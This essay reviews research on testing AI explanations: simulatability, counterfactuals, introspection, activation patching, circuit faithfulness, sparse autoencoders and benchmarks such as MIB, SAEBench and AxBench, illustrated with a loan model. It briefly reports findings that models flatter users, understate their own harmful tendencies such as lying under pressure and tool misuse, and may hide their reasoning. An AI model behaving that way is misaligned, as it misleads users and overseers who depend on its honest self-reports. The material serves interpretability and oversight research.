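An observer may predict a model well just by knowing the subject. Kim and colleagues tested explanations of small classifiers for diabetes, credit and reoffending. A language model with no tools for examining the classifiers wrote explanations that scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5, and beat every method that did examine them. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important input, such as glucose for diabetes. The language model's score fell to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 according to their text. It had evidently been describing what usually predicts diabetes, which happened to match the original classifier.

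Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found the same problem when language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers. They balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong half the time, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Observers who saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which means they shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another used words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", yet the two methods had identical average scores.

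Hiding the class names creates another shortcut. When Poché and colleagues renamed the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, the explanation that scored highest was one they had designed to be worthless, which only named the class the classifier had chosen. The observer learned from it that Class_0 meant "surgeon" and could then solve the task unaided. The researchers recommend always including such an explanation for comparison, and testing mostly on the classifier's errors, where knowledge of the subject helps least.

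NSG reduces this problem, because the predictor has the same knowledge with and without the explanation. But an explanation can help by reminding a weak predictor of textbook facts. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. Depending on the family, NSG was 28.0 to 33.2 per cent with the replacement explanations and 30.2 to 35.9 per cent with the models' own. So explanations from a model that had no part in the decision produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Two models that agree may have used similar criteria, so the replacement explanations aren't necessarily false. Still, an NSG of 35 per cent is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than it first appears.

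### Good predictions from a wrong account

Two models can make the same decisions for different reasons, so an explanation that lets an observer predict both equally well may describe how only one of them works. This may not matter to an applicant, but a developer who wants to know how the model will treat an unfamiliar kind of application needs to know whether the explanation describes how that model works.

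An observer can also predict a model's answers wrongly from a faithful explanation. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that gives the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks, then answers that pigs can't. If it answers this way because it wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it has followed its explanation, but the test still counts a mismatch.

NSG is also an average over cases where the models had no evident reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues accept that it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case, and leave open how it relates to cases where a model tries to hide its reasoning.

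### Asking what would have changed the answer

People who are refused a loan often want to know what would have got them approved. A model that makes these decisions can answer with a self-generated counterfactual, such as "I would have approved you on an income of £30,000". This is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, so a tester can check it by changing the income to £30,000 and submitting the application in a new conversation.

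Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, built datasets on income, house prices and heart disease, each with two to four attributes and fewer than 2,000 possible cases. They ran seven models on every case, so they knew exactly where each model's answer changed. A counterfactual was valid if it reversed the answer, and minimal if no smaller change would have reversed it.

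When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one that was far from minimal. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but on house prices they exceeded the necessary change by an average of 42 per cent of the dataset's range. To turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 often chose the largest house possible, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

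When asked for the smallest change that would alter their prediction, the models mostly suggested changes that were too small. On the income data, average validity fell from 97 to 36 per cent. No model found an exact minimal counterfactual in more than 32 per cent of cases on any dataset, and reasoning models did no better than others. Unstable answers weren't the main cause of these failures. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of the failed counterfactuals on the income data still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

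This is compatible with the positive NSG results. An observer can often predict an answer by knowing whether higher income helps or hurts, but the applicant needs to know how much income is enough. An applicant who trusted a counterfactual that understated the income needed would earn the extra money, reapply, and be declined again.

### Training models to be predictable

Developers can also use an observer's success at predicting the model as a training signal. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as the user's opinion, and ran the model with and without them. Another model, the simulator, read the reasoning written with the cue and predicted the answer the model gave without the cue. When the simulator was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training made the rewritten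 version more likely and the original less likely.

The score was the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the simulator identified as influenced and the share of uninfluenced answers that it identified as uninfluenced. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the share of influenced answers identified rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent.

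In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning presents "no" as the moral verdict. After training, the model argues that eating it was inconsiderate, writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answers no. The trained model still flatters the user but now discloses that it is doing so. An auditor would still prefer this because a disclosed influence is easier to find and correct.

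The improvement was narrow. On more varied counterfactuals, such as the same question about a different substance, simulators improved by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, they improved because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its reasoning became more informative. The researchers saw no transfer between training on cues and training on varied counterfactuals. Training also helped much less with cues against an answer than with cues in favour of one. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34 to 72 per cent for cues in favour but only from 53 to 57 per cent for cues against. So a loan model that had learned to disclose the influence of "the manager expects a refusal" might still leave out the influence of "the manager would not want an approval". *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports broader generalisation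 from training models to predict the effects of edits to real prompts, but mixed results from training them to write explanations.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) also uses simulatability as a training objective, but notes that a predictable model can still have a bad policy. "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would be an excellent explanation if it were true, because anyone could use it to predict when the model refuses, but the policy it describes would still be bad.

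In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce the results of existing interpretability methods. The models learned to describe what their features encode, how their activations affect one another and which input tokens influenced an output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, they could answer some questions unlike those in training. But the results they were trained on are themselves explanations, so the models will probably learn any errors in them as well.

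### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

Li's team found that training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This bears on a dispute over whether models have privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that an outsider with the same evidence could not have. If they do, their explanations are worth asking for even when a stronger model could write more fluent ones.

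In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, so they concluded that it was using information that its recorded behaviour didn't contain.

The NSG study also found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations borrowed from other models did. The advantage appeared in all five model families and ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. It held even for the Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning that could explain it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how they would answer altered questions. The training changed the models' behaviour, and their predictions then fitted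 the new behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained to describe.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, calls another experiment the most carefully controlled. Researchers trained models to make choices using a randomly drawn weight for each attribute, then asked them to report the weights. The reports correlated with the true weights at about 0.5, while models without this training guessed at close to chance. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from common sense. But training might have stored a description of the preferences along with the preferences themselves, in which case the models were recalling that description instead of observing their own decisions.

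*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the sceptics' main alternative to self-knowledge, which is that models predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. One group found no further advantage for self-prediction after accounting for this similarity. The objection also applies to the NSG result. Mayne's team took explanations only from other model families, so their comparison can't distinguish self-knowledge from resemblance. A nearly identical model from the same family might have explained the reference model's answers just as well.

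*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models that had no special training. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each model's stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. The overview calls the evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own internal states mixed.

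Blandfort and Pawar (2026) report the broadest negative result in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured 12 models and variants on nine evaluations of behaviour such as flattery, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. In the flattery test, for example, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school subject when the user objected. Models then predicted these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

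| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, without asking anyone | 0.53 |

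Asking a model about itself therefore predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general. Models differed a great deal in some of these behaviours, so self-knowledge could have improved the predictions. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were no better at identifying their own tendencies. When the question was about "you", models understated harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points compared with the same question about a generic agent.

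Blandfort and Pawar asked for general forecasts, while the NSG study asked models to explain a decision they had just made, which is easier to do in specific terms. Most of the other positive results came from models with special training, and even those findings conflict. Blandfort and Pawar report that a model trained on records of its own behaviour partly describes itself as it was before that training, whereas Guo's team found that self-descriptions changed along with the model. The evidence so far supports at most a small advantage in particular tasks, so a lender shouldn't accept the loan model's account of itself just because it comes from the model.

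Better prediction experiments may not settle the dispute. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a self-report should count as introspection only if it beats what another model can infer from the same text, but that test would still face Lindsey's resemblance problem. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking inside the model to see whether the same computation produces both the decision and the report. For the loan model, that would mean finding the components through which the postcode affects the decision and checking whether the written reason also depends on them.

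## Testing claims about which internal components do the work

Suppose the lender's vendor claims to have found the components through which the postcode influences the decision. In a language model, these are usually attention heads and MLPs. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer. An MLP is a small network of neurons in the same layer that processes each position in the text separately. To test the vendor's claim, an evaluator has to change what those components compute and observe how the decision responds.

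### Copying an activation from one run into another

The basic method is activation patching, which turned "Paris" towards "Rome" in an earlier example. For the loan model it has four steps:

1. Run the model on the applicant's original form, which has the disfavoured postcode, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a form that differs only in the postcode, and record how strongly it prefers "decline" to "approve".
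3. Run the second form again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the first run.
4. Measure how far the preference moves back towards its value in the first run.

Researchers usually measure the preference as a logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the difference here is the logit for "decline" minus the logit for "approve". The result is then a fraction:

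share recovered = (patched − second form) / (first form − second form)

If the logit difference is 3.0 on the first form, −1.0 on the second and 2.0 after patching, the component has recovered 3.0 / 4.0, or 75 per cent, of the postcode's effect.

A tester can also copy in the other direction, from the approved form into the declined one, to find out whether the component is necessary for the refusal. The two directions can give different results if two components each carry enough information about the postcode to cause a refusal. Patching either one into the approved form then causes a refusal, but replacing only one in the declined form doesn't prevent it.

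Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned patching into a pass-or-fail test. They trained two small models to translate English requests into database queries, but included the database's column names in only one model's training prompts. A model passed on a pair of prompts if changing a column name changed its preference, if patching one layer at that word recovered at least 90 per cent of the change, and if the layer that worked most often across all pairs also worked on that pair. The model trained with column names passed on 76 of 100 pairs, and the other passed on 59.

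A model that never saw the column names in training passed more than half the time, so a single pass is weak evidence that a model has learned to consult them. Ordinary accuracy separated the two models at least as well. When each was tested in the format it was trained on, the two models wrote exactly the right query 94 and 72 per cent of the time. The first three layers accounted for 89 per cent of the first model's passes. Patching an early layer at the changed word is nearly the same as putting the original word back, so a high recovery there is unsurprising.

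### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is a claim about many components at once. The standard criteria for testing one come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences that mention two people. For example, if a sentence first mentions Mary and John visiting a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should add "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers call this task indirect object identification.

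Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with a refinement called path patching, which changes a head's activation only along chosen routes. This let them separate each head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

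To test the circuit, they knocked out the heads outside it and ran what was left. In the definitions below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, K is a set of components to knock out, and F is the average logit difference between the right and wrong names.

- Faithfulness: the circuit does the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the circuit and the model still behave alike after the tester knocks the same components out of both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K in the circuit.
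- Minimality: every component v in the circuit matters, so there is some K for which also removing v makes a large difference, |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|.

Completeness tests whether a circuit leaves out redundant mechanisms. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one of them is faithful, but if the tester knocks that one out of both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still produces the answer. Similarly, in GPT-2, knocking out all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over their function.

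The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it was 87 per cent faithful. Every head mattered at least a little. Completeness held for randomly chosen sets K, but a search for the worst sets found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the model's whole preference for the right name. All the MLPs also kept running during the tests, so the 26 heads did not do the task alone.

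Perhaps the best evidence for the circuit is that it led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When an added sentence repeated the correct name, Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent, while a sentence that mentioned John again had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

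### Subtracting the score of an empty circuit

A loan model that declines most applicants may favour "decline" even after a tester has knocked out every component, and a circuit shouldn't get credit for that. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study model internals, therefore use a normalised score:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

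Ablating a component means disabling it. Suppose the logit difference for "decline" is 3.0 in the full model, 2.0 with everything ablated and 2.4 with only the circuit intact. The simple ratio, 2.4 / 3.0, makes the circuit look 80 per cent faithful. The normalised score subtracts the fully ablated value from both numbers, giving (2.4 − 2.0) / (3.0 − 2.0), or 40 per cent.

A score of 1 means the circuit has the same average preference as the model. The score can exceed 1 because some components reduce the preference for the right answer, and a circuit may leave them out. A circuit that scores 1.5 does the task better than the model, which makes it a worse description of the model.

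### How the scores depend on the method

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on some other input. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies between those inputs. If every input is a loan form, they preserve whatever the component contributes to reading loan forms in general, while zero ablation removes that too.

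The choice of replacement values can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they probably weren't carrying information about any particular city. A vendor could zero some neurons in the loan model, see the decision change, and wrongly conclude that those neurons carry the postcode.

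Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-scored the indirect-object circuit using different ablation methods. Its score rose substantially when they ablated connections between components instead of whole components. It fell when they resampled activations instead of using their means, and when they ablated at every position in the text instead of only those the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, which ablates connections at specific positions, gave a median score well above 100 per cent.

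Even with the method fixed, the score varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The average can therefore be near 100 per cent even if the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many sentences. For the loan model, this means a circuit that is faithful on average may not describe how the model handled a particular applicant's form, which is what she wants to know.

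Miller and colleagues think the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so no single ablation is correct. Zero ablation tests how the model works out that it should produce a name at all, while mean ablation leaves that information in place and tests only how the model picks the right name. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the scores are arbitrary, but it means a faithfulness score can't be interpreted unless the vendor also describes the ablation, the inputs and the metric.

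The inputs used to find a circuit matter too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 circuit found on indirect-object sentences about two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people.

### Testing what a component carries

Ablation tests whether components matter, but a vendor may make a more specific claim, such as that a component carries only information about whether the applicant's income is below £20,000. Causal scrubbing tests claims of this kind. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes it as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

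Such a hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable. If the component carries only whether income is below £20,000, then its activation on one applicant's form should be able to replace its activation on the form of any other applicant below that line. The tester makes many such swaps throughout the model, always between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and the hypothesis passes to the extent that the model's behaviour stays the same. If the component also carries the postcode, some swaps will bring in a different postcode and change the decisions. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts, applies the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether brackets balance.

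The hypothesis that everything in the model matters always passes because it allows no swaps, so a tester has to prefer smaller or more specific hypotheses. The method also treats each route through the model separately. Miller and colleagues note that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes a full test impractical.

In an interchange intervention, the tester uses a proposed algorithm to predict how a change to the model's internal values will change its output. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two-digit numbers. The hypothesis is that the model carries the one and that certain features hold the carried digit, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. The tester runs the model on 17 + 25 but gives those features the values they had on 30 + 47. Without the carried one, the algorithm's answer to 17 + 25 is 32, so the hypothesis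 passes this trial if the model also answers 32. The score is the proportion of trials in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

Matching a specific wrong answer is harder than disrupting the right one, so a high score is strong evidence that the features play the proposed role on those inputs. But the tester has to think of the right algorithm first.

*Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that a tester who tries only the wrong algorithms may miss a real structure. Geiger (2025) unifies patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis under causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm accurately summarizes a more complicated system.

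### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation of a network can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 different readings as a set of logic gates, all consistent with its activations. Two different algorithms also achieved perfect scores under interchange interventions, and 159 ways of mapping them onto the network passed.

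In these tiny networks, the number of explanations rose steeply with size, from a median of 38 circuit readings to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in language models, which learn a great many tasks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in large models needs to show why.

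*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. About half of the combinations produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale then summarised each circuit in a short standard statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen statements disagreed 73 per cent of the time. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers.

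Some disagreement is expected because the ablation partly defines the task, but using the same ablation throughout reduced disagreement only to 70 per cent. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, statements about layers alone disagreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real, but two competent analysts could still easily report different locations. The study covers one old model and one task, and just over half of the circuits came from a single metric because the others often yielded no circuit.

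Circuits that differ in structure might also represent the same computation. Mahale cites a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues that found structurally distinct circuits with the same function. In Mahale's own data, however, the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The most practical reply is that an explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If the lender only wants to stop the postcode affecting decisions, any circuit that lets it do so is enough. Predicting what the model will do with unfamiliar forms requires more evidence, because explanations that agree on the tested inputs can disagree on others. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee,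 Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that leads the model to use masculine words might respond to "doctor", which would suggest bias, or to "man", which would not. Finding out which requires texts with doctors who aren't men or men who aren't doctors.

### Models with a known circuit

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing their methods on models whose mechanisms they already know. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the parameters of a tiny model, with no training. One such program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An earlier study used it to grade three circuit-finding methods, and all three seemed to miss part of the true circuit.

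Miller and colleagues traced the error to the answer key, which assumed zero ablation while the methods used resampling. The disputed connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as necessary, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection appears to do nothing. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both the answer key and the methods, and had all three methods score connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly. So even when the source code is known, which components are necessary depends on how the task is defined.

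Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. A compromise is to train a model so that it has to use a chosen circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained such a model for the indirect-object task and included it in their benchmark.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, has two tracks. The first compares methods of finding circuits, on tasks that include indirect objects, arithmetic and school science questions. Its models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, and the benchmark combines their normalised faithfulness, f, into two scores:

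CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

Here k is the proportion of the model's connections in the circuit, from 0 to 1. CPR measures how well the circuit does the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's, including where the model does badly, and 0 is best. CMD is therefore the metric to use when trying to explain why a model made a mistake.

The table compares some methods on the indirect-object task. The AUROC column shows how well each method identified which of the model's connections belong to the known circuit (0.5 is no better than guessing).

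| Method | CMD on GPT-2 (0 is best) | AUROC on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, a fast approximation | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes, which use no interventions | 0.42 | 0.71 |
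| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Patching every connection had the best CMD on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that running it on fewer examples may have hurt its results. Information flow routes did poorly on GPT-2 but about as well as the leading methods on the known circuit. So a good faithfulness score on one model doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right connections in another. Attribution patching with integrated gradients on inputs did best overall.

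The second track uses interchange interventions to compare methods of locating a variable, such as the carried digit or the country a city is in. Distributed alignment search was the best of the original methods. It trains directions in the activations until swapping them has the effect expected from the algorithm. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. No method found clear evidence of a carried digit. In Llama 3.1, the best layer scored 65 per cent, and in Gemma 2 the results were at chance. The models may add in some other way, or represent the digit in a form that these methods can't detect. The benchmark excludes questions that the model gets wrong, so this track can't show whether a method explains errors.

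*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Combining several circuit-finding methods raised the best CPR on the indirect object task for GPT-2 from 2.30 to 2.43. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so these circuits do the task much better than the model they come from. Filtering out connections with inconsistent effects gave some of the best CMD scores. No method scored best on both measures.

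In the second track, one team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search. This raised the average score for locating the variable that represents a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't use, because the method itself learns to compute it. Higher scores in this track may therefore reflect more powerful search tools rather than better explanations.

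### Checking attribution graphs

For larger models, researchers often draw attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contributed to one particular answer. They usually build these graphs by training substitute networks, called transcoders, that imitate the model's MLPs using a small number of active features. The graph then describes the substitute, so researchers have to check it by intervening in the original model. Anthropic did this when it swapped the "Texas" features for California ones, which changed the answer to Sacramento. This was a demanding test because the graph implied a specific new answer.

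Yavuz examines a similar demonstration by the company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons it had picked with an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. The neurons evidently mattered, but Goodfire's write-up doesn't report how it removed them or whether removing fewer would have been enough.

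Yavuz ran a comparable experiment on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, but did not retest those neurons. Each question had two steps, such as getting from The Lion King to its hero and from the hero to his enemy. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 26 of 32 cases, the model's answer then began with the intermediate name, such as "Simba", which never happened with random neurons.

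Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. On the *Lion King* question, four to eight neurons were enough to reverse the preference, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. A diagram showing only one of those subsets would be accurate about the neurons it included but would omit others that could have the same effect.

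A further control used activations from an unrelated two-step question. These also removed typically 85 to 92 per cent of the preference for the right answer, so part of the original effect came from disruption rather than the transfer of "Simba". The vendor of the loan model could run the same control on its postcode components. Activations from another applicant with the same postcode should not change the decision, and activations from an applicant with a favoured postcode should reverse it.

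## Testing descriptions of what a model represents internally

Before researchers could swap the "Texas" features for California ones, someone had to find and label those features. Suppose the loan model's vendor similarly claims that a certain direction in the activations stands for "poor neighbourhood". A sparse autoencoder probably found the direction and another language model probably wrote the label, and either the direction or the label could be misleading.

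### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x from the model and makes two calculations:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here h is a longer list of numbers, one for each feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a feature is active when its number is above zero. Training adjusts the parameters W_E, W_D, b_E and b_D to minimise

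loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is small when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The term ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the features' values, so penalising it pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the size of the penalty. An early example, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, decomposed a layer with 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

As Šekrst and Geld point out, this loss does not reward features for being understandable to people. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited features gives every activation its own feature. It could then rebuild each activation perfectly with a single active feature, but nobody would learn anything from it.

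### Scoring a label

After a language model labels a feature based on texts that activate it, testers check the label on new texts. In one test, a model uses only the label to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In SAEBench's version, the model uses the label to sort activating texts from random ones, and the score is its accuracy. Such tests provided some of the early evidence for sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that their features scored as more interpretable than those from comparable methods.

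The choice of test texts can decide the result. Suppose the vendor's feature is active on 110 texts in a sample. The ten that activate it most all describe poor neighbourhoods, so the labelling model writes "poor neighbourhood". Of the other 100 texts, 20 describe poor neighbourhoods and 80 merely contain a postal address, so "postal address" would have been a better label. If the tester mixes the ten strongest texts with ten random inactive ones, the label sorts all 20 test texts correctly. If the tester instead draws the ten activating texts from the other 100, the label identifies only about two of them, and the score falls to about 12 out of 20, compared with 10 for guessing.

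Karvonen and colleagues avoid this mistake by sampling texts across the whole range of activation strengths. Their sorting test can still miss texts that fit the label but leave the feature inactive, because random texts seldom include them. Feature absorption is one cause of such gaps. Text about pigs could activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature, but the penalty is smaller if the "pig" feature covers both ideas and "mammal" stays inactive for pigs. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" might be active on all but an arbitrary 5 per cent of words that start with S. A "poor neighbourhood" feature could stay inactive for one postcode that has its own feature, and a lender who monitored the "poor neighbourhood" feature would miss every applicant from that postcode.

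A label with a perfect score could also describe something that merely accompanies the feature's real trigger. According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI researchers who automated labelling for GPT-2's neurons in 2023 acknowledged this limit and warned that such a label may fail when the texts change. The score also doesn't measure how the feature affects the output. To measure that, researchers have to intervene on the feature, which *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes as the other main way to interpret features.

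### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight tests, mostly using Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters.

| Test | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Puts the rebuilt activations into the model and measures how well it still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Scores labels by the sorting test |
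| Sparse probing | Tries to detect a known concept, such as sentiment, from one to five features |
| Feature absorption | Looks for words that a first-letter feature misses |
| RAVEL | Moves features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model places Paris in Japan but still thinks its people speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removes gender features from a classifier of professions that wrongly relies on gender |
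| Targeted probe perturbation | Removes the features for one class and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work |
| Unlearning | Suppresses biology features and checks that the model fails biology questions but not others |

Designs that did well on one test often did poorly on another. As the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, label scores and reconstruction of the activations improved, but absorption got worse for every design. Matryoshka, a design that learns broad and narrow features together, was least affected. At typical sparsity it did best on five of the eight tests, though it reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other designs. A vendor who quotes only a label score or a reconstruction score may therefore have features that often fail to activate when they should.

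Sparse autoencoders detect concepts much better than single raw numbers from the activation do, but that is a weak comparison. Karvonen and colleagues note that other baseline methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the tasks.

### AxBench and the case for simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two tasks, detecting concepts in text and steering a model towards them. It took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the public labels of features in two Gemma 2 models. For detection, GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that contained each concept, along with some misleading ones that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the researchers altered the model's activations to make it bring the concept into its answers. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction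 and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

One of the simplest rivals, difference in means, needs only a subtraction:

w = mean(x⁺) − mean(x⁻)

Here x⁺ stands for activations from passages with the concept and x⁻ for activations from passages without it. Multiplying a new activation by w gives a detection score, and adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model.

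| Method | Detection, AUROC (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe, a simple classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
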